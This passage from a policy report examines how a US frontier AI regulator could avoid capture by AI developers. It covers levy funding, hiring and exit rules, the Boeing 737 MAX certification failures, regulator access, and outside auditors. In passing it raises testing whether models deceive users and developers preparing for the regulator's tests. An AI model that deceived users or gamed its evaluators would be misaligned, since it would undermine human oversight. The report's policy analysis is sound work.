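The fixed levy works only if Congress sets the total to be collected, not just the rate. If each developer paid, say, 1 percent of its AI revenue, the regulator would gain whenever a developer grew. That is close to the incentive that worried Kisin and Manela. A fixed total avoids this but can become too small over time, so the law should raise it automatically in line with the salaries the regulator has to pay to hire technical experts.

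All five developers could still lobby Congress together for a smaller total. A permanent levy would give them fewer occasions to do so than the FDA's five-year renewals give the drug industry, because the levy would continue without a new vote. It would also remove an occasion for Congress to examine the regulator's performance, so regular public audits would matter more. A permanent levy with a fixed total looks like the best of these options, but the case for it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

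### Keeping industry money out of standard-setting

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that US brokerage firms fund. Nine days later, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by two former government AI officials and a technology policy expert, responded that such a body should separate its work into three parts: specifying what counts as safe and tested, building testing infrastructure, and carrying out evaluations. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications. Developers, perhaps through an existing engineering body such as MLCommons, would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use.

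The proposal directs most of its protection to the specifications, where a small concession could do a lot of harm. If a developer got the specification for a dangerous biological capability weakened slightly, every later test could be run honestly and still miss the danger. Testing tools look like a safer use of the companies' money, since outside experts can examine the software and check whether it works.

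But tools and standards are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. A specification might require testers to find out whether a model can deceive its users. If the shared software can only detect simple lies, the standard will cover only simple lies in practice. Developers who choose which tools to build could weaken a standard without funding the people who wrote it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to decide what to build, and developers would have to pay whether or not they liked the choice.

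Neutral funding is also hard to find. The Council on Foreign Relations wants "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence standard-setting. Taxpayers could fund the regulator instead, but developers can lobby Congress to cut an annual appropriation. A foundation might want particular standards and, like a company, could stop paying. A compulsory levy might be safer than either, even though every dollar would come from developers, because they could not withhold the money or choose how the regulator spent it.

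No one has tested this division of funding on an AI regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' closest comparison is with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good argument against letting a developer pay for its own evaluation, but a weaker one against a levy, because a bond issuer could switch agencies and a developer paying a levy could not switch regulators.

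## Setting rules for hiring, rotation and departure

A secure levy would give an AI regulator the money to hire good people, but many of them would come from AI developers and might expect to return. People already move between AI companies and government in both directions. Britain's AI Security Institute hired its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. The campaign group Revolving Door Project (2026) tracks AI companies that have hired senior officials from the Biden administration. It also notes that Michael Kratsios, who directs the Trump administration's AI policy, used to be a managing director at Scale AI.

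These moves don't prove capture, but a regulator needs rules about whom it may hire, which companies its staff may work on, and what jobs they may take when they leave.

### Why a future job can make an official lenient or strict

An employee of the regulator who hopes to work for a developer one day might go easy on it to win its goodwill, or she might be unusually thorough to show how good she is. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, explain that her incentive depends on what the developer wants from her. She gains by enforcing the rules energetically if it wants technical skill and knowledge of those rules, but by being friendly if it wants someone who can influence her former colleagues.

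The prospect of a job in industry could make some staff at an AI regulator stricter and others more lenient. A tester who discovers that a model can help someone build a weapon has shown a skill that every developer needs. Her manager, who decides whether the discovery should delay the model's release, has less to gain from being strict and might offend one of only about five possible employers.

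### Salaries just below a threshold

For a year after leaving, senior US officials may not contact their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf, although they can still give advice behind the scenes. They also may not represent or advise foreign entities. These limits apply only to officials whose base salary reached a threshold ($172,400 in 2021), so those who hope for a job in industry have a reason to stay just below it.

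Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, looked for such people in federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021. The data contain nearly 22 million annual records, not 22 million employees as the paper says, so someone who worked for ten years appears ten times. If nobody cared about the limits, the number of employees at each salary should change smoothly across the threshold. In 33 agencies, far more people than expected earned slightly less than the threshold and fewer than expected earned slightly more, even after the researchers allowed for people stuck at the top of a pay grade. They estimate that 49 percent of staff in these agencies respond to the limits, and that staying below the threshold costs them an average of $6,400 a year.

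The best evidence that people do this on purpose comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. For years, many of its middle managers were exempt from the limits. According to the watchdog group POGO, the agency had argued that the limits made it hard to recruit talented people from industry. The exemption ended in April 2014, and only then did SEC salaries begin to cluster below the threshold.

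The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In a draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues from July 2023, three months earlier, 31 percent of staff responded and the average sacrifice was $11,000.

The same draft includes a formula for how much salary an official would give up to avoid the limits:

share of salary given up = (λ × θ × τ) ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside job offer, θ is how attractive the outside job is compared with the government one, and τ is the share of future private earnings that the limits would cost the official. She discounts future money at rate r, and her pay grows at yearly rate μ. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of an offer each year, the outside job is one and a half times as attractive, and the limits would cost her a thirtieth of her later earnings. If r is 10 percent and μ is 4 percent, she would give up about 8 percent of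 her salary, or roughly $14,000 at the 2021 threshold. If an AI developer's offer were five times as attractive as her present job, she would give up about 28 percent.

It is harder to show that these officials are also more lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that a typical agency with clustered salaries imposed 8.9 fewer rules than other agencies, and that its rules required 2.1 million fewer hours of paperwork a month. But this compares whole agencies, which differ in many other ways. Those with clustered salaries tend to be more independent of the White House and to deal with better-paying industries. Fewer rules are also not necessarily bad for the public.

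A comparison within the SEC is more convincing. When the exemption ended, only lawyers above the salary threshold lost some of their outside opportunities. They then increased their enforcement activity relative to lawyers below the threshold. This suggests that limiting what officials can do after they leave can make them stricter while in office.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate the effects of other policies. The figures below come from their October draft and their summary of it.

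| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year limits | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend them to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

Doubling the limits achieves little in the model because officials can escape them by holding down their salaries, and they will give up twice as much pay to avoid a ban that costs them twice as much. An AI regulator could prevent this by applying the limits to everyone with certain duties, whatever their salary.

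The large effect of better detection is less certain. The July draft assumes that the cost to an official of being lenient rises with the square of her leniency. Under that assumption, doubling the cost cuts leniency by about half. Closer supervision may well work better than a longer ban, but the 50 percent figure comes mostly from the assumption.

### Lawyers, prosecutors and patent examiners

deHaan and colleagues compared SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms with those who stayed. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31 percent left for such firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm in the top quarter for such work, rather than one with a middling amount, was associated with 28 percent higher damages in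 the lawyer's earlier SEC cases and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charging the company's chief executive.

This supports the idea that officials enforce strictly to show off their skill, but the study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. It would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by arguing against filing any. deHaan and colleagues also found some evidence of weaker enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, possibly because contacts matter more than courtroom skill in those jobs.

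Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, found the opposite pattern among federal prosecutors. Those who later left for private practice had been more lenient toward corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly when a big law firm was involved. Prosecutors have a lot of discretion in corporate cases, many of which end in negotiated settlements. A law firm that earns its fees from such settlements may be more impressed by a reasonable negotiator than by an aggressive one.

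The clearest sign that officials favour future employers comes from US patent examiners, some of whom went to work for law firms whose applications they had examined. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) summarises a study of these examiners by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The difference was much smaller when outside events, such as a recession, reduced examiners' chances of being hired, which suggests that firms were not simply hiring people who already agreed with them. Later inventors also cited these patents substantially less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard.

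An official who approves AI models would have a job more like a patent examiner's than a trial lawyer's. She would repeatedly make decisions about a few companies that might later hire her, often on technical grounds that outsiders could not easily check.

Some evidence also suggests that exit rules can help. *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, describes a study of insurance commissioners by Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva. She found that 38 percent moved to the insurance industry after their terms, and that commissioners were more lenient in their financial oversight before such a move. Oversight was stricter where laws restricted these moves.

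### Sharing a former employer's outlook

Officials can favour a company without wanting anything from it. The evidence for Kwak's three channels of cultural capture (identity, status and relationships) comes largely from experiments unrelated to regulation. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. Kwak argues that the revolving door strengthens group identity among regulators, because the lobbyists they meet often had jobs like theirs recently. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

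Findings from a trivia quiz may not apply to how regulators set a bank's capital rules. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on things like officials' social lives are hard to find.

The best measurement comes from *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024), which collected the career histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and the results of over 19,000 reviews of companies' financial statements. Most of the accountants had worked for one of the four big accounting firms that audit most public companies, so someone from Deloitte might review a company whose auditor was Deloitte. To see which reviewers missed errors, the researchers looked at statements that companies later had to correct.

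SEC review teams caught 32 percent of errors in companies' accounts when no reviewer had worked for the company's auditor, but only 16 to 19 percent when one had, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which describes the published version of the study. The 2024 working paper put the difference lower, at about 30 percent. Reviewers who had worked for the auditor were less likely to ask about the items that later proved wrong, and they pushed back less against companies' answers. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. It was also weaker among those who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC.

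These accountants were reviewing their former employer's clients, not the employer, and had no obvious personal stake in the result. Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious. Loyalty is one explanation, but a reviewer trained at Deloitte may also have learned to regard Deloitte's methods as normal, and so overlook the same mistakes its auditors do. A recruit from an AI developer, too, might both like her old colleagues and share their assumptions about which tests are good enough.

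The SEC seems to have been aware of the risk, but not of how long it lasts. In their first year, accountants had only a 3 percent chance of reviewing a company that their former employer audited, but in their second year the chance rose to 25 percent.

Which company a recruit worked for may matter more than whether they worked in industry at all. In a smaller part of their data, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. An AI regulator could therefore hire from the developers, as long as it kept recruits away from their former employers' models.

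### Rotation and no-return rules

An inspector who works inside a company for years may start to see it as her own. Kwak describes a 2010 visit by Consumer Financial Protection Bureau staff to a big financial company. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the man replied. He worked for the bank's main regulator, which stations staff inside large banks.

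The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to reduce this problem among its resident inspectors, who work full-time at nuclear power plants. It has long limited them to about seven years at one plant, which gives them time to learn how it works. Its managers also visit the plants to check that inspectors are still objective. Nobody seems to have measured whether these rules make inspectors stricter, for example by comparing what they find in their first and last years. The best direct evidence on rotation may be a 2004 laboratory experiment by Klaus Abbink. When he repeatedly paired players with new partners, bribes fell by almost half. But bribery in a game is a poor guide to whether an honest inspector gradually becomes too trusting.

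Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so a strict inspector might later need a promotion from someone whose plans he had obstructed. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators.

In 2012 Japan created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority with a no-return rule, which bars its staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear energy, although the law allowed exceptions in the first five years. The new regulator has been stricter in some ways. In 2024, for the first time, it rejected an application to restart a reactor. But Japan had also introduced tougher safety standards, and public opinion had changed, so the effect of the no-return rule is unknown. The rule also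 doesn't stop officials from talking to each other. In 2022 the regulator's staff held informal meetings with the economy ministry about letting old reactors run longer, before the regulator's commissioners had formally taken up the subject.

A rule against returning to a ministry also leaves staff free to take jobs in industry. Incerti (2025) studied former Japanese civil servants and found that firms' wish to hire useful people only partly explains where those officials go to work. Ministries also direct benefits in ways that protect their officials' long-term careers.

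Japan's no-return rule could be useful in the United States, because the main proposals would put a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. An ambitious official at the regulator might hope for promotion to an office that helps AI companies sell abroad. The rule would remove that incentive, but it would also limit her career, so the regulator would need to offer senior posts of its own.

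Rotation between companies would be fairly easy to organise. The regulator could station two inspectors at each developer for three years and replace them at different times, so that one always knew the company well. Replacing an inspector would lose less useful knowledge than at a nuclear plant, because AI methods change so fast. But with only five developers, inspectors would carry one company's secrets to its competitors, so the regulator would need strict confidentiality rules. Rotation would also not counter assumptions that all five companies share.

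### The case against closing the door

One objection to a blanket ban on industry jobs is that good people would refuse to work for the regulator. The simulated losses in Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model are small, but officials in that model can avoid the limits by earning slightly less. A ban that nobody could avoid might deter many more people. It would probably deter young AI researchers most, because they have most of their careers ahead of them and few employers outside the industry can offer them the same work.

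The public can also benefit when a company hires a former regulator. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' firm-specific share-price volatility was about 7.5 percent lower in the quarter after such a hire. The firms also borrowed less. They found little evidence that regulators treated the firms more leniently in the two years before or after the hire. A developer that hired someone from the regulator's testing team might similarly get better at finding dangerous behaviour in its own models.

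Emery and Faccio, however, found that companies were more likely to win contracts from an agency after hiring officials who had left it within the past two years. These companies were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, which raised the government's costs. The study found no increase in contracts when the official had left more than two years earlier. These findings concern purchasing rather than safety decisions, but they suggest that an official's contacts and inside knowledge lose much of their value in about two years.

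As a compromise, De Chiara and Schwarz propose that the government let an official join the company she monitored only if she reported that its product was dangerous. In their model, a company deals with a long series of officials, each of whom looks for evidence of such danger. By hiring an official who kept quiet, the company publicly shows her successors that leniency is rewarded, without making an explicit deal. The rule prevents this, because a job given to an official who reported danger can hardly be a reward for silence.

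This would be risky in AI. An official who honestly found nothing wrong with a safe model would lose the job as well. De Chiara and Schwarz also assume that officials cannot invent unfavourable evidence, but tests of AI models often leave room for interpretation, and a tester who wanted to work for a developer would have a reason to exaggerate. De Chiara and Schwarz warn that a company that can affect its product's safety might invest less in it so that it could hire officials more often.

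The model in *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) favours choosing officials who are initially more sceptical of industry than the public is, but who change their minds when they get useful information. Suppose the best policy for the public has a strictness of 5 out of 10, and a developer's lobbying can shift a persuadable official down by 2. An official who starts at 5 ends up at 3. One who starts at 7 ends up at 5, and the public also gets the information that the developer produced to persuade her. An official who starts at 5 and can't be influenced would stay there, but the developer would have less reason to produce the information.

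Interviewers would struggle to tell how far a lobbyist could shift a candidate's views, so resistance to lobbying cannot be a precise hiring criterion. Its importance suggests that the regulator should not reject a candidate just because she has publicly criticised the developers. But hiring only critics would increase the risk of capture by safety advocates.

### Rules for a frontier AI regulator

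Existing AI institutes appear to rely mainly on the rules for ordinary civil servants. At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, federal ethics rules generally keep new employees off specific cases involving a former employer for one year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, though the agency can make exceptions. The period is two years if the employer gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 before they joined the government. In Britain, civil service rules let the government delay or restrict the next job of staff who leave the AI Security Institute. Staff at the European Union's AI Office must tell the European Commission about new jobs for two years after they leave, and senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues for one year. None of the three seems to have published stricter rules for people who come from frontier developers.

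A one-year recusal, during which an official takes no part in a case, is probably too short, because the SEC accountants were still missing more errors after three years. But AI companies change their methods and staff faster than accounting firms do, so ties to them may weaken sooner. Three years would be a reasonable start, and the regulator could then check whether recruits still miss more problems at their former companies. Recusal should also cover indirect ties. For example, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, so a recruit from either should not test Anthropic's models.

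A rule that keeps testers off their former employer's models would be workable for most staff. If 12 of a regulator's 60 testers came from developer A, the other 48 could still test A's models. The rule would be harder to apply in small specialities. If only five testers understood biological weapons and three had come from A, only two could test A's models for that risk, and the regulator would need to borrow experts from a university or national laboratory. Letting one of the three join the testing team under supervision would be risky, because in the SEC study a single reviewer with a tie was enough to make a team less effective.

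Equity is a bigger problem in AI than in most industries. Suppose a recruit owns $4 million of shares in developer A. A decision that reduced A's value by 5 percent would cost her $200,000, perhaps a year's salary. She would also gain from being too strict with A's competitors, so recusing her from work on A's models would not be enough. Federal law already makes it a crime, with some exceptions, for officials to work on matters that affect their own investments. It also lets many of those who have to sell defer tax on the gains. An AI regulator should go further and require all technical staff to give up shares and options in every frontier developer before they start.

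A company whose shares do not trade publicly may be able to decide when former employees can sell them, which would give it power over those who had joined the regulator. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company then dropped the requirement. Congress could make any such agreement unenforceable against someone who works for the regulator.

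The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000, while leading AI researchers can earn many times that. An AI regulator should have its own pay scale, as the SEC already does. The pay gap will remain large whatever Congress does, but better pay would reduce the attraction of leaving, which is θ in the formula above. It would also help the regulator recruit people who want to do public service for more than a year or two.

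Exit rules should be strictest for people who decide whether to block models. A two-year ban on working for any developer they had ruled on would fit Emery and Faccio's results on contracts, although nobody has tested it for safety regulators. The present one-year ban on contacting the agency is weaker, because a former official can still coach a company's lobbyists. Testers could have lighter limits, such as a permanent ban on working on cases they handled. Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog for varying the rules in this way, after finding that how former officials move to big companies differs greatly by agency and role.

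Two years away from frontier research could ruin a career, so the regulator should pay former officials during the ban. If eight senior officials left each year and each received $300,000 a year for two years, the regulator would be paying 16 people at a time. This would cost $4.8 million a year, or 2.4 percent of a $200 million budget. Former officials could teach or do public research while being paid, and the regulator could stop the payments if they took a job with a company the ban doesn't cover.

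## Securing information that does not depend on the companies

An official who owns no shares in any developer and doesn't want to work for one may still approve a dangerous model if only employees of the company that built it know it is dangerous. Rules about officials' jobs and investments don't give the regulator that information.

### An honest regulator who knows too little

*Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2014) models how this can happen. The paper starts from the debate over banks after the 2007 financial crisis, when Congress chose to strengthen the regulators instead of breaking up the banks or leaving the market alone. In the model, the regulator wants to serve the public, but only the company knows what each possible policy would lead to. Finding out independently is expensive, especially in a complex field. The company can therefore get a policy that favours it,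 as long as the regulator would find a ban or no regulation even worse.

A simplified version with invented numbers, which isn't McCarty's own mathematics, shows why complexity helps the company. Suppose the harm from a policy is the square of its distance from the best one for the public. If the regulator writes a rule unaided, it typically misses by a distance σ (the Greek letter sigma), which grows with complexity. A ban does 25 units of harm, because the public loses a useful technology. An unregulated company would choose a policy 6 away from the best one, which does 36 units of harm. If the company proposes a policy that is *s* away from the best one, the regulator will accept it as long as

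s² ≤ the smallest of σ², 25 and 36

In a simple field where σ is 2, the company can get a policy that does 4 units of harm. Where σ is 4, it can get one that does 16. Once σ passes 5, only the threat of a ban restrains the company. If the regulator cannot ban anything and σ is 6 or more, the company gets the policy it would have chosen without a regulator.

Hiring testers who reduce σ from 4 to 2 would cut the harm from 16 to 4. Stricter ethics rules would not change σ or the harm, because the official already wants what is best for the public.

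*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models an agency that can learn only by watching how a company regulates itself. If the two want different things, the company puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. Similarly, an AI developer that expects its own safety tests to delay a release has a reason to run fewer of them. A strict AI regulator would therefore have to require certain tests by law or run them itself.

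Wallach thinks two of McCarty's assumptions are highly questionable: that a regulator can always get accurate knowledge by spending enough, and that companies fully understand the harm they might do. Both are doubtful in AI because even developers only partly understand their own models. Accepting the developers' preferred policy is therefore riskier than McCarty's model suggests, but outsiders also have a better chance of finding something new. In 2025, OpenAI reported that government testers had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the company's engineers had first thought harmless.

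Moss and Carpenter think American drug regulation overcomes the problem of complexity through the information it produces. A company has to run clinical trials and give the regulator the results before it can sell a drug, so the power to refuse approval also produces evidence.

A regulator that lacks information can also write rules that need less of it. *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (Weber, 2012) proposes this for finance, where it could mean limiting what a bank may do instead of checking its risk calculations. An AI regulator could similarly require strong security for every model above a certain size, whatever the developer's tests showed. Such rules are easier to enforce but cruder, and they would sometimes burden the developers of harmless models.

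### Too much information

A company can also gain control over how an agency makes rules by sending it excessive information, which *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) calls information capture. US law requires agencies to consider every comment they receive, and sets almost no limit on how much anyone can send. Companies send letters, technical memos and formal comments, then petition the agency to reconsider. Groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, so the companies do not have to convince them, and fewer people are left to point out what is wrong or irrelevant in the companies' submissions.

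This can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the company isn't trying to manipulate them. If the company doesn't intend it, it isn't capture in the strict sense, but the public is no better off.

A frontier developer could easily overwhelm a regulator with test results. AI tools make long documents easier to write and to read, but they cannot find a test result that the company left out. The regulator could ask for a short summary in a standard format, with the raw data attached, and require a senior executive to sign a statement that the summary omits nothing important. Wagner also suggests giving an agency's own experts time to draft a rule before interest groups are involved. That would suit AI well, provided the agency has experts who can write the draft.

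### What the regulator did not know about the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software, called MCAS, in both crashes. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors of that type. On the Indonesian flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep it up.

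The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees, including those paid by Boeing, approve designs on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87 percent of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The agency at first kept the review of MCAS, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that it handed final approval to Boeing late in the process. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act for the agency.

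The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes to the plane, and Boeing did not list MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but key certification engineers later told investigators that they did not. In Boeing's simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The House investigators found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that they had told the agency.

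The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An AI developer could likewise follow every testing rule and still release a dangerous model if the rules let it decide what to disclose.

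### Capture or incapacity?

In its report, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's poor oversight. Congress had encouraged the system of delegation, so a congressional committee has some reason to blame the agency instead. The inspector general put more emphasis on incapacity, citing outdated guidance, poor communication, and engineers who struggled to combine certification with oversight. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that the FAA was still short of engineering resources. But the inspector general also found that the system did not give Boeing employees enough independence when they did work the FAA had delegated to them.

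There is some evidence that Boeing meant to mislead the FAA. In January 2021 it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one charged. The deception is better evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing for information than of capture, because a company that had fully captured its regulator would have had little need to deceive it.

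Other evidence does suggest capture. The House investigators described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA knew about the software and was deciding whether to let the plane fly again.

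von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation, blames the crashes on decades of lobbying by Boeing for the right to certify its own planes, and on the FAA's growing dependence on manufacturers' fees. The lobbying may have mattered. The point about fees is doubtful, because most of the FAA's money comes from aviation taxes and the Treasury.

Capture and incapacity probably both contributed to the FAA's failures on the 737 MAX, but incapacity is enough to explain why it missed the danger of MCAS. An office of 47 incorruptible people with the same information would probably have missed it too. The FAA's engineers did raise the problem with the rudder cables, but their managers overruled them, so more engineers would not have helped there.

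### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but put more limits on it. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each employee who will act for it, and must check the assumptions behind certain new features before it delegates the rest of the work. The act also forbids managers to interfere with these employees and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers.

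The act also required an outside panel to review delegation at Boeing and other manufacturers. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the agency agreed with all of them, according to *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (FAA, 2024).

The new law did not quickly fix the FAA's oversight. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency's methods for finding and fixing problems in Boeing's factories were not effective. Two recommendations from the inspector general's 2021 audit are also still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models,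 as Boeing did with MCAS.

The FAA has meanwhile returned some of Boeing's powers. Each new aircraft needs a certificate that it is safe to fly, and the agency had stopped Boeing from issuing these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these planes in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The agency found that production quality was similar whichever of them issued the certificates, so it let Boeing issue all of them again from July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

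Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing was a sensible way to check delegated work, and AI regulators could do something similar. A regulator that relied on developers' tests for most models could run its own tests on a random sample and compare the results. But Boeing's employees knew which weeks were theirs, and probably knew that the FAA was comparing results. The comparison also covered only the last step in building each plane, so it can't show whether Boeing's staff would now report a flaw in a new design, such as the one in MCAS.

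### What AI regulators and institutes can see

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models mostly by agreement with developers. In 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Cooperation can give testers deep access. For example, OpenAI has let the British institute test unreleased versions of its safeguards, use models with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. A company that felt under investigation might not have offered this much access.

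Under a voluntary agreement, though, the developer decides which version the testers see, how early they see it and what else they can examine. It can also withdraw from the agreement. An institute that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model. Developers may find the federal reviews ordered in June 2026 harder to refuse, but an executive order is easier to reverse than a law.

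Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had enforceable legal powers to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can demand access to a model, including its source code, and test the model itself. A company that refuses or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the market.

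These powers also have limits. The office normally has to start by requesting documents, and it may not know to ask for the results of a test it hasn't heard about. The law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. The powers are also too new for anyone to know whether the office will use them firmly.

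None of the three has resources close to a developer's.

| Body | Access to models | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand documents and access | More than 125 staff (2025), many of whom do other work |
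| OpenAI, for comparison | Complete | About $5 billion on computing power for research and development (2024) |

The OpenAI figure, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, leaves out salaries and is still more than fifty times the British institute's whole budget. A regulator doesn't need to match that spending, because testing a model takes far less computing power than developing one. But it needs enough computing power to repeat a developer's most important tests and to run some that the developer has not thought of.

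von Knebel warns that a regulator can become more dependent on industry if it borrows expertise without building its own. Staff on loan from a developer might set up an excellent testing programme that nobody could run after they left. The brief recommends combining outside advice with real expertise inside the agency.

### The minimum a regulator needs

A frontier AI regulator would need at least four things to avoid depending on what developers choose to tell it:

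- **Guaranteed access.** The law should let it examine any frontier model, including those used only inside the company, and see the company's test results, training records and staff. Developers should have to report major changes made after testing, since the FAA's certification engineers missed the change to MCAS.
- **Its own testers and computing power.** If the regulator tests a model only on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see which tests it runs and prepare for them next time. A model's files are also valuable to thieves, so some tests might have to take place on secure machines that the regulator controls at the company's own site.
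- **Incident reports.** Tests before release will miss some dangers. California already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, although a federal law could override this. As with the FAA's scheme for airlines, lighter penalties for prompt reports would encourage companies to make them.
- **Protected whistleblowing.** Employees should be able to go straight to the regulator, whatever confidentiality agreements they have signed, and get their jobs back or be compensated if the company punishes them. Many whistleblowers contacted the House committee about the MAX, but by then two planes had crashed. One call to the FAA about the simulator test in 2016 could have been worth more than all of them.

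Access and technical staff would help most when the regulator lacks the capacity to evaluate companies, and incident reports and whistleblowers would help most when companies conceal information. None of these measures forces the regulator's managers to act on its findings. The regulator should therefore record its testers' conclusions in writing and require any manager who overrules them to explain why.

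A regulator with a budget of $200 million a year could afford to do its own testing. Sixty testers at $500,000 each, including equipment and overheads, would cost $30 million. Another $50 million for computing power would bring the total to $80 million, or 40 percent of the budget. These are rough figures, and the cost of computing power could rise quickly as models become able to work on longer tasks, which take longer to test. If Congress kept the budget fixed while testing costs outgrew it, the regulator would gradually have to go back to relying on the developers' own results.

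## Choosing and paying outside auditors

A regulator that cannot afford to run every test itself could require developers to hire outside auditors, which are private firms or non-profits that check whether a company follows the rules. Auditors would add expertise the regulator lacks. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that reports bad news. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

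### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, the court that created the system required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who file false reports.

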